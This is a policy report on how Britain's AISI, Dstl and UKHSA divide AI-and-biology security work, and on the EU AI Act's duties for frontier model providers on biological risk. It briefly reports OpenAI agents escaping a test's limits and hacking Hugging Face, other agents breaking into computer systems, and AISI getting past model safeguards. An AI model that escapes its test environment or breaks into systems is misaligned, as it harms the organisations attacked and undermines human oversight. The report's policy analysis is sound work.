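The reasons for keeping test questions secret also apply to a list of the tasks that Dstl reviews. Naming the reviewers could expose them to pressure from hostile states, and even a general account of who is responsible for what might reveal a gap. A small team can also sometimes get an answer faster by phone than through a formal agreement. Kyle told the Munich conference that the government could not discuss some test results publicly but would share them with allies.

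Most of these reasons do not apply to a short statement of who does what. Without naming a pathogen, the government could say whether Dstl reviews weapons-related findings, whether UKHSA assesses the public health consequences, and who decides when they disagree. It already publishes which department or agency leads on each of the 15 outcomes in its biological security strategy. For example, the Ministry of Defence is responsible for microbial forensics and UKHSA for the national biosurveillance network.

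*Britain's biological security strategy*, a King's College London commentary on a government report, criticises the report for giving little detail on how "siloed" bodies such as UKHSA and Dstl should carry out the strategy together. Secrecy makes this weakness harder to correct. Members of Parliament cannot tell whether AISI and UKHSA cooperate in private or hardly speak to each other, because the public record would be the same in either case. A UKHSA scientist with a concern about an AI model may not know whom to contact. A classified document may already answer these questions, but only for those allowed to read it.

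It would be better to publish the responsibilities and keep the tests, results and reviewers' names secret. This could draw attention to a gap, but Parliament has reason to ask questions about a gap that the government knows about and has not closed.

### Limits on staff and laboratories

Few people combine expert knowledge of dangerous pathogens with an understanding of AI and the right clearance. The AI Security Institute expects its new virologist to work at least nine days a fortnight, with three days a week in the London office, so that person could hardly also hold a substantial job at Porton Down. UKHSA would find it hardest to lend its specialists during a serious outbreak, when a warning about a model might be most urgent.

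Pay makes the problem worse. AISI offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, including a technical allowance that adds at least 60% to the base salary. This helps it compete with technology companies. But if Dstl and UKHSA pay their scientists roughly AISI's base salary, AISI may take experts from the organisations whose advice it needs. Secondments would avoid some of that loss if the scientists returned to their home organisations afterwards.

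The government has announced more than £1.83 billion to modernise the country's main biological laboratories as a Network of National Biosecurity Centres. The Animal and Plant Health Agency's site at Weybridge receives £1 billion, and Dstl's site at Porton Down receives £580 million. *Project Andromeda* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that the Porton Down money covers modernised infrastructure and a new biological defence laboratory. Another £250 million over the current Parliament is apparently for UKHSA's planned site at Harlow in Essex, although the progress report prints "Harwell".

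The July progress report says departments will use their expertise and capacity to support one another. But it lists agreeing the network's "main collaboration and shared capability areas" as a task for the following 12 months, so the government had committed the money before the three organisations had settled what they would share.

Harlow is the least certain of the three projects. Ministers chose the site in 2015 for UKHSA's predecessor, Public Health England, but in July 2026 UKHSA was still waiting for final approval of the business case. It had restarted the programme and reviewed the costs, and hoped to start looking for a main construction contractor within a year. Until the new site opens, the agency must rely on its existing laboratories, some of which are at Porton Down, close to Dstl's.

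The delay probably has little effect on AISI's routine tests, which use written questions and harmless organisms. It would matter more if confirming an AISI finding required work with a dangerous pathogen. UKHSA would then have to do that work in laboratories it also needs for outbreaks, or leave it to Dstl.

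## Who directs AI and biological security in the British government

The British government coordinates its work on biological threats through the Biological Security Strategy, which it published in June 2023. Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) five months later, so the original strategy included no role for a body that tests frontier models. Ministers have since moved AISI to another department and increased its budget, but they have not given it legal power over developers.

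### Fifteen outcomes and their lead departments

The strategy covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks that affect people, animals or plants. It sets 15 outcomes under four headings, each with at least one lead department or agency. The table follows the list in the UK government's progress report of 14 July 2026.

| Heading | Outcome | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Biothreats Radar; data sharing; regular exercises | Cabinet Office |
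| Understand | Public information | UKHSA |
| Prevent | Responsible innovation | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| Prevent | Stopping states and others from obtaining or using biological weapons | Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a joint unit of several departments |
| Prevent | Reducing the spread of diseases and pests | Health, environment and foreign departments |
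| Prevent | Border security | Home Office |
| Detect | National biosurveillance network; rapid introduction of diagnostic tests | UKHSA |
| Detect | Microbial forensics | Ministry of Defence |
| Respond | International response | Foreign Office |
| Respond | Tested response plans | Cabinet Office |
| Respond | Vaccines and treatments within 100 days | Health department and UKHSA |
| Respond | Decontamination | Environment department |

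The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, leads on four outcomes and on the governance of the whole strategy. UKHSA leads on three and shares the lead on a fourth with its parent department. Dstl is not the named lead on any outcome, but it runs the forensics consortium for the Ministry of Defence.

A lead department is responsible for progress but cannot give orders to other departments, so officials need somewhere to settle disagreements. Every three months, a director general (a senior civil servant one rank below the head of a department) chairs a meeting on the strategy's priorities. Departments report their progress twice a year to a central database, and attendees at the quarterly meeting discuss plans for risks that affect several departments. A chief scientific subgroup on chemical, biological and radiological security also meets quarterly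 to advise on policy and challenge it. Officials hold separate quarterly meetings with the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Either the directors general or the scientific subgroup could be well placed to discuss AISI's findings. The government wants the directors general to use their meetings over the next year to make sure departments take account of rapid advances in technology. But it has not said in the progress report who attends, so AISI may have a regular seat, an occasional invitation or no role.

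Fourteen departments and agencies share the Biothreats Radar, a system that combines outbreak reports with other data on human, animal and plant diseases. Officials used it during the hantavirus outbreak of 2026 and plan to add classified data. But it tracks pathogens, so an AI model that makes one easier to produce would not show up in it until someone fell ill.

### Where AISI appears in the strategy

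The progress report mentions AISI only under responsible innovation. It lists the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 among the year's achievements and says a second edition will follow within 12 months, to help inform policy on the risks of combining AI with biology. That part also covers guidance for organisations that hold genomic data, a fund for engineering biology companies and the screening of DNA orders.

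AISI does not appear under the outcome on biological weapons, even though that entry includes work on AI, such as a paper on AI risks that British officials presented to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials that could be used in chemical and biological weapons. AISI does not appear under detection or response either. The government says it must make more use of frontier models in biosurveillance, but it gives AISI, which studies those models, no part in the work.

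A reasonable explanation is that AISI's work is a form of prevention, since it looks for dangerous capabilities before anyone has used them. The government also leaves some secret work out of the report, and an organisation can contribute to an outcome without being named under it.

Even so, AISI's main role in the published plan is to supply reports. If AISI found that models had become much better at helping novices recover a virus, UKHSA might need to change its diagnostic tests and the health department might need to reconsider which vaccines it stockpiles. The plan does not make anyone responsible for turning an AISI finding into such a decision.

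### The July 2026 reorganisation

On 22 July, eight days after the progress report came out, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, the department that led on responsible innovation. The Department for Business and Trade took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the Cabinet Office. The culture department took on telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, as did responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector.

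AISI and the rest of DSIT's work on responsible innovation may therefore now be in different departments. Policy on safe innovation in biology would fit in the new business department, but the Cabinet Office did not say in its July fact sheet who would take over that part of the strategy.

Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, which is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce that became AISI in 2023. The new body is responsible for the government's overall AI strategy and for using AI to help growth and public services, but it does not test models. It sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which brings together Number 10 and the Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister and Cabinet most directly.

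Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell run AISI as its two directors, and the Cabinet Office is responsible for it. Narayan, the AI minister, holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends Cabinet. The taskforce works more directly for the prime minister, with support from his adviser on AI. Jade Leung was that adviser until the end of September, when she became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office, which said the government would appoint a new adviser. Her two roles give the taskforce a direct source of advice on AISI's work, but this link depends on her alone and could easily be lost.

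On 30 November, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This could matter for biological risk because Dstl answers to the defence secretary, UKHSA to the health secretary and AISI to another minister, so only the prime minister has authority over all three ministers. The announcement did not name the committee's members, but if the defence and health secretaries join, it could settle disputes that officials cannot, such as whether Dstl should interrupt other work to check an urgent AISI finding.

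AISI's move to the Cabinet Office probably makes cooperation easier, because AISI now belongs to the department that coordinates the biological security strategy and manages the Biothreats Radar. A new agency in the Cabinet Office group will also take over security vetting, which AISI's biologists must pass. But the move leaves much the same conflict that existed at DSIT, because the Cabinet Office is also responsible for spreading AI through the civil service. Ministers who want departments to use more AI therefore also oversee the body that warns about its dangers.

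### AISI's letter to the prime minister

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham on 29 November about the growing risks of frontier AI, and he asked them to publish the letter the next day. Burnham read two passages from it to a parliamentary committee, according to the transcript Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Byrne is a Labour MP and chairs the House of Commons committee that oversees the business department.

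In one passage, AISI's directors told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the other, they said they believed, also with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, where the directors write that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and may not be adequate for much more capable systems.

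None of these passages mentions biology. Burnham's remarks to the committee were mostly about AI that improves itself and cyberattacks, including one on the Department for Work and Pensions. The warning about safety techniques is still relevant to biological risk if it covers the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with weapons. AISI has repeatedly found ways past those safeguards, and anyone else who got past them would get more useful help from a more capable model.

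### Testing without legal powers

AISI can take a warning to the prime minister, but it cannot force a developer to do anything. It still needs developers' agreement to test models that the public cannot download, although the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued in 2023 that only governments could test models for national security risks.

A developer can therefore influence what AISI learns. It can offer a model weeks or only a few days before release, with its safeguards switched on or off, and with more or less information about how it was trained. If AISI receives a model late, it may have time to run the written biology questions but not a study with volunteers. AISI can report that it needed more time, but it cannot delay the release.

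In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in AI regulation, including the lack of a statutory power to access models and of a power to stop dangerous activity. The committee also considered safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' claims and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

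These gaps would matter if, for example, AISI found shortly before a release that a model could reliably guide a novice through recovering a dangerous virus. AISI could tell the developer, brief ministers and consult Dstl. A large company would have strong reasons to postpone the release, including its reputation and its obligations in other countries. But if the company disagreed with AISI's biologists, no dedicated AI regulator in Britain could order it to wait.

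AISI does not need permission to test models that anyone can download, but it may not see them until they are public. By then, users will have made copies that neither the developer nor the government can recall. A right of access would help only if it applied before release, and Britain would find it hard to enforce that right against a developer with no business in the country.

There is a case for keeping access voluntary. Companies may speak more openly to researchers who cannot fine them, and the arrangement has given AISI early access to many leading models. AISI can also change its methods without waiting for Parliament or defending each request in court, whereas a law written around today's tests could be outdated within a year.

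The disadvantage is that goodwill can change. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan in September after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still considered companies' voluntary commitments sufficient.

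In October, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). AISI and senior officials appeared at the same session. The committee formally oversees the business department, but AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, so the reorganisation has also made it less clear which MPs should oversee the institute.

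### Plans to legislate

Ministers have spoken about legislation for some time. The campaign group ControlAI reports that Kyle, when he was technology secretary, said Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. In the July progress report, the UK government promised that, when parliamentary time allowed, it would "scope options to legislate" on the recommendations of the biological security strategy, including the dual-use risks of AI in biology. This is the plan most directly relevant to biological risk, but it commits officials only to examining possible laws, and that government left office the same month.

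In October, under the new government, Narayan said that ministers would legislate "wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. In November, Burnham called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. He wants to pursue this through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. For now, the Prime Minister's Office says he has "asked" companies to be transparent and is "offering" AISI's expertise for independent evaluations.

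The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Officials are also drafting an All Pandemic Hazards Bill, for use in response to any pandemic pathogen. The government has not presented either bill as a way to require AI developers to report that a model has gained a dangerous biological capability.

ControlAI proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator with power to set and enforce safety standards. This would give the authority to the body that already has the technical knowledge. It could also make companies more guarded with AISI's researchers, since anything they disclosed might lead to a penalty. Ministers could reduce this problem by giving the power to a separate regulator and keeping AISI as its technical adviser, but the regulator would then have to persuade a court using evidence AISI might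 want to keep secret.

A narrower law might be easier to agree on. It could require developers to give AISI access to their most capable models before release and to report serious biological findings, while leaving decisions about release to ministers. AISI would still need Dstl or other specialists to help judge those findings, but it would no longer need a developer's permission to start testing.

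### The National AI Biosecurity Initiative

The government has moved faster on funding. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million is for the AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for improving biosurveillance and developing medical countermeasures against priority pathogens.

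AISI receives an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The effect on its annual budget depends on how long the money has to last. Spread over three years, for example, it would add £40 million a year to AISI's stated budget of £66 million, an increase of about 60%. HM Treasury did not say how much would go to AISI's work on biology.

In the period covered by the July progress report, the government had also announced £115 million to defend against threats from AI. The money was partly for using AI to improve biological security and partly for reducing the risks of autonomous AI agents. It is unclear whether the October initiative includes any of it, so adding the figures could count some of the money twice.

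The AI Biosecurity Lab will operate independently. Its first tasks are to detect emerging threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The Cabinet Office says a scientific advisory committee will support the lab, and the government also hopes to attract charitable funding. The lab will work with Britain's medicines regulator on health emergencies and on rules for medicines designed with AI.

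UKHSA, Dstl and the Animal and Plant Health Agency are partners in the wider initiative. HM Treasury did not say how much of the £65 million each would receive, or whether they would control it.

The Cabinet Office mentions AISI only as an example of how the lab should work, with technical experts from industry and universities and enough autonomy to move quickly, and does not name the institute as a partner. Dstl is therefore the only public body with an announced role in both AISI's model assessments and the lab's defensive work.

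### Assessing models and building defences

The separation between AISI and the lab makes some sense. AISI tries to get models to do dangerous things, while the lab wants to use them to find infections and design treatments. These jobs require different staff and measures of success. A non-profit lab that collaborates with universities and AI companies is also a poor place to keep the test questions and classified threat assessments that AISI uses.

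But the lab needs to know which threats to prepare for. If AISI found that models were becoming particularly good at helping people alter one group of viruses, the lab might develop a test for those viruses first. It could concentrate on another threat if AISI found that most of the models' advice still failed at the same laboratory step. The lab would need only a reliable judgement about which risks were growing, not the models' dangerous answers.

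In return, the lab could help AISI improve its tests, particularly those of how much models help experts. Its scientists will use frontier models for months on real biological problems, which no written test can fully reproduce. They should learn which kinds of advice work, where models make mistakes, and when a general-purpose model can operate a biological tool without expert help.

The Cabinet Office could pass information between AISI and the lab, since it is responsible for AISI and announced the lab. Dstl could too. An informal arrangement might be enough while both organisations are small, but because the lab is independent, the government should decide early who may receive AISI's findings and what the lab must report back.

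### Support from the companies that AISI tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to the lab, twice as much as the government. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, plus model access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and hopes to provide access to its models, and the British company Basecamp Research will contribute its biological AI models and expertise.

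The Cabinet Office says the lab has up to £300 million in support, but two-thirds of that is model credits, which are prepaid use of a company's product. The lab cannot use them to pay a virologist's salary or buy laboratory equipment, and they may cost the company less to provide than their stated value. The lab will have to pay for most of its other needs from the government's £100 million and any donations.

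The arrangement creates a possible conflict of interest because AISI also tests models from both companies. If AISI concluded that a new model from one of them was too dangerous to release, ministers might be slower to publish the finding or to propose a law that the company opposed. They would know that a public dispute might put an important biosecurity project at risk. AISI and the lab are separate organisations, so the company could not directly punish AISI's researchers by withdrawing support from the lab.

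The risk would grow if the lab came to depend on one supplier. Researchers who build their software around a particular model can find it expensive to switch, especially when the credits run out. The companies might also learn from the lab's requests which pathogens worried the government or where its defences were weak, unless the agreements limited what they could see and keep.

Onwurah raised a related concern about the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a role at Anthropic that she described as global lobbying, and he intended to remain at ARIA. In her September letter, published by the House of Commons, she called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made. Her concern was about an individual rather than a donation,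 but it shows that MPs were worried about Anthropic's links to public research before the company agreed to support the lab.

There are also good reasons to accept the companies' help. The most capable models belong to private developers, so without donated access the lab would have to pay for it, and heavy use could consume much of its budget. Trusted access may be even more valuable than the credits, because ordinary safeguards can block questions that vaccine researchers need to ask. If attackers might get past those safeguards, defenders should not have to work with less useful versions of the same models.

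It also seems fair for companies whose products may increase biological risk to help pay for defending against it. The lab will not license models or decide whether they are safe to release, so accepting credits does not make it a regulator funded by the companies it regulates. Working with several developers makes it less dependent on any one, and AISI's additional £120 million comes from the government.

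On balance, the donations are worth accepting, provided that the companies cannot withdraw them because of AISI's findings. The Cabinet Office's announcement includes no rules on conflicts of interest. The government could publish the main terms of the agreements, fix the value and duration of the credits in advance, and keep the officials who negotiate with donors out of decisions about AISI's results. It should also decide who will check the lab's security, since researchers with access to less restricted models would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted the same help.

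## What the EU AI Act requires of model providers on biological risk

The European Union has legal power over AI developers that Britain lacks. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce the risk that those models could help someone cause biological harm, and to report on it to the AI Office. But these companies do not need the office's approval to release a model, and they largely choose their own thresholds for unacceptable risk.

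### Which models carry systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

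Regulators cannot easily measure capability in advance, so Article 51 uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Suppose that an invented company, Ostrel, trains a model called Ostrel 2 with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

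6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

Ostrel 2 is therefore well over the threshold, and Ostrel must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing it or of learning that it will. The company can argue that the model does not carry systemic risk, but the Commission may disagree. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it can act autonomously or use tools.

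In July 2025 the computing-power threshold captured every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The European Commission can change it without the full legislative process. But computing power is a crude guide to biological risk, because a smaller model with the right training data could contain more knowledge of viruses than a larger one. This is a particular problem for specialised biological models, which may not count as general-purpose.

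Article 55 then requires Ostrel to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and cyberattack. None of these duties mentions biology. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk appears in recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, which helps courts and officials interpret the law but creates no duties. The recital names the ways in which AI could lower barriers to developing or using such weapons. The detail is in the Code of Practice.

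### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the full text. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

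*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers biological risk. Meta, which has in the past let anyone download its models, has not signed, so the AI Office has no ready-made set of commitments to check it against.

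The signatories also belong to a taskforce that discusses how to apply the Code, which first met on 30 January 2026. Companies could use it to compare their biological tests and agree on common thresholds.

### Assessing a model for biological risk

Suppose Ostrel has signed the Code. At least two weeks before releasing Ostrel 2, it must complete a safety framework that explains how the company will assess the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing the framework. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model more dangerous than any it has already built.

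**Identifying the risk.** Ostrel must consider biology because the Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code defines CBRN risk as the risk of enabling "attacks or accidents", which covers terrorists as well as the careless amateurs GovAI is concerned about. But the examples that follow are all about weapons and related materials, so a company that concentrated on them could easily neglect accidents.

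**Modelling scenarios.** Ostrel next writes scenarios for how the harm might come about. In one, a beginner uses the model to try to produce a known virus. In another, a trained biologist uses it to solve a problem that specialists have failed to solve. The Code leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the company. Ostrel must also gather information that does not depend on its own model, for example by reviewing the scientific literature, interviewing experts or checking what other models can already do.

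**Evaluating the model.** The Code suggests much the same methods as AISI uses: question sets, practical tasks, attempts to break safeguards and uplift studies with volunteers. It also suggests tests that stand in for secret ones, which it calls "proxy evaluations for classified materials". Ostrel's testers must get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could. This may mean giving it extra tools or retraining it, and testing a version without safeguards. The evaluation team needs biological as well as technical expertise, and should have at least 20 business days for most tasks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That is enough time for written tests but not for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks.

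Ostrel must use the results to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The Code allows it to give a probability or a verbal score such as "moderate". A precise probability could be misleading, given how little evidence there is about real attackers.

**Setting risk tiers.** For each of the four named risks, a company must define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Ostrel might choose these three:

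| Tier | Ostrel's definition | Safeguards Ostrel would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model answers written biology questions as well as specialists do | Refusals and basic monitoring |
| 2 | The model raises novices' success at a harmless laboratory task by at least 15 percentage points, compared with the internet alone | Strong filters, and vetting of users who need sensitive help |
| 3 | The model helps experts solve dangerous problems that similar experts cannot solve without it | No general release |

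**Deciding whether the risk is acceptable.** Ostrel's model clearly reaches tier 1. In a trial with 200 novices in each group, 94 succeed with the model and 70 with only the internet, an uplift of 12 percentage points. This is below the limit for tier 2, but the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 22 points, so the true uplift could well be above that limit.

The Code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty. The margin must also allow for the model improving after testing, testers underestimating its abilities, and someone later breaking its safeguards. Ostrel therefore treats the model as having reached tier 2. A company with a smaller margin could leave the model in tier 1 based on the same trial.

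If Ostrel finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It may have to restrict or cancel the release.

**Applying safeguards.** Ostrel adds filters and limits the most sensitive biological help to vetted researchers. These safeguards must withstand deliberate attack. Ostrel must consider how to distribute the model, and it decides not to let people download Ostrel 2 because they could remove the safeguards. The Code also encourages companies to reduce biological risk without making models unnecessarily worse at useful medical research.

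Ostrel must also protect the model from theft. At a minimum, its security must account for a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million and several months to spend on the attack. The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if people can already download a more capable one.

Ostrel must normally appoint independent evaluators before release. It can go without them if it makes a genuine effort to find qualified people, such as a 20-day public call, and fails. This could plausibly happen in biology, since few specialists have the right expertise and fewer still are independent of the large developers.

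Ostrel can also avoid outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Under the Code, the earlier model can be one released before July 2025, even if it did not go through the full assessment, provided that the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Companies therefore don't have to repeat expensive tests on minor models, but a weakly tested model can become the standard for later ones.

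After release, Ostrel must give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exemption applies. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, but it may if publication would materially increase the risk.

### What the AI Office receives

Ostrel must send the AI Office a model report by the time it releases Ostrel 2. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change its mind. It also describes the tests, compares the model's scores with people's where possible, and includes at least five randomly chosen question-and-answer examples from each relevant evaluation. A biologist at the AI Office could use these examples to check whether Ostrel marked the answers sensibly.

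The report is due on the day of release, so the AI Office may have no time to read it before the public can use the model. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later. It must still send an interim report straight away, with its reasons for going ahead, but the detailed test results can wait. A biologist might therefore not find a serious mistake in them until about three weeks after release.

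Companies can also redact a report where national security law requires it. An American developer that tests its model with classified information might have to withhold the biological results most useful to the AI Office.

Ostrel must update the report if it has good reason to think the original justification no longer holds, for instance because new training has made the model more capable. For its most capable models, it must also send a new version at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code gives HERA and ECDC no role in any of these steps, so they will learn about a report only if the AI Office or the company tells them.

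### When a danger becomes a serious incident

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code adds deadlines that run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The deadlines apply even if the company only has reason to suspect that the model contributed. The biological examples in the table are invented.

| Harm | Deadline for first report | Biological example |
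|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | A toxin attack puts a waterworks permanently out of use |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days | Thieves copy a model that can guide novices through dangerous work |
| Death | 10 days | Someone dies from a pathogen produced with a model's help |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | A hobbyist falls seriously ill after following a model's advice |

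The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The deadlines suit cyberattacks better than outbreaks, because doctors may take weeks to recognise an unusual infection and investigators may need months to discover that the person responsible used a chatbot. The company's 10 or 15 days may not begin until then, unless its own monitoring alerts it sooner.

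A dangerous capability that has not yet caused harm is not a serious incident. If Ostrel discovered that its model could reliably guide a beginner through producing a virus, none of the four deadlines would apply. The deadlines probably do not apply to the five cases of worrying biological work with Claude that Anthropic reported either, unless someone suffered harm that the company has not described.

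The Code treats some of these situations as near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company may have to reassess its framework or update its model report after a near miss, but near misses have no fixed reporting deadline of their own. The company must complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. If the model is still unreleased, the full report is not due until release.

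This is a serious weakness in the rules for biology, where the most useful warning comes before anyone is ill. A better rule would require companies to tell the AI Office within a few days when a model reaches a new biological risk tier, whether or not they plan to release it. Such a rule might discourage some companies from looking for dangerous capabilities, but the Code already requires them to look.

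### The AI Office's powers

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models released before the duties took effect, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three increasingly severe powers. The AI Office can require a company to provide documents and information (Article 91). If that information is insufficient, or the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). It can also require a company to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93).

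The Commission can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If Ostrel had a turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could still be fined up to €15 million.

These powers would let the AI Office act on a biological finding in ways AISI cannot. For example, it could ask Ostrel for the full data from its novice trial, have outside biologists repeat part of the work, and require stronger filters if they found more uplift than Ostrel had reported. A recall would be less useful for a model that people had already downloaded.

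The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments on which EU lawmakers reached political agreement in May 2026, left this system largely unchanged. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in employment, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use, and banned systems that generate certain kinds of sexual material. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these amendments but lists no changes to the duties on systemic risk, and it includes CBRN incidents among the risks that companies must address. The Commission has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which an employee could use to report a company that hid a worrying biological result.

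### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start by discussing with companies how they assess and reduce risk, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It will use its formal powers if these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The AI Office used those powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than thirty providers received requests. The questions covered safety, security and copyright.

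The Commission's public statements have since concentrated on AI agents that broke into other organisations' computer systems. In September, a spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine, recall or compulsory evaluation, or any request specifically about biology.

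These cases could still affect biological risk, because they may settle whether the Act covers a model before its release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question about models that escape from a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies. Signatories to the Code commit to managing risk throughout development, but many of the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market. If the Act does not cover unreleased models, the AI Office may have little power over a company that discovers a dangerous biological capability in a model and keeps the model for its own use.

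Limited staff may also lead the office to focus on incidents that have already happened. Soares reports that the office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, told Soares that regulators should not ignore biological risks just because there had been no visible "warning shot".

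### Should companies set their own thresholds?

Ostrel chose its own tiers, safety margin and standard for acceptable risk. It could have set tier 2 at an uplift of 30 percentage points instead of 15, and the same trial would then have put the model safely in tier 1. A competitor might define the tier by written tests, and the two companies' results could not then be compared. Both have a commercial interest in thresholds that allow them to release their models, and a company about to reach a threshold can rewrite its framework.

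Critics also doubt that the AI Office can check what companies tell it. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue in an open letter that Uuk summarises that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

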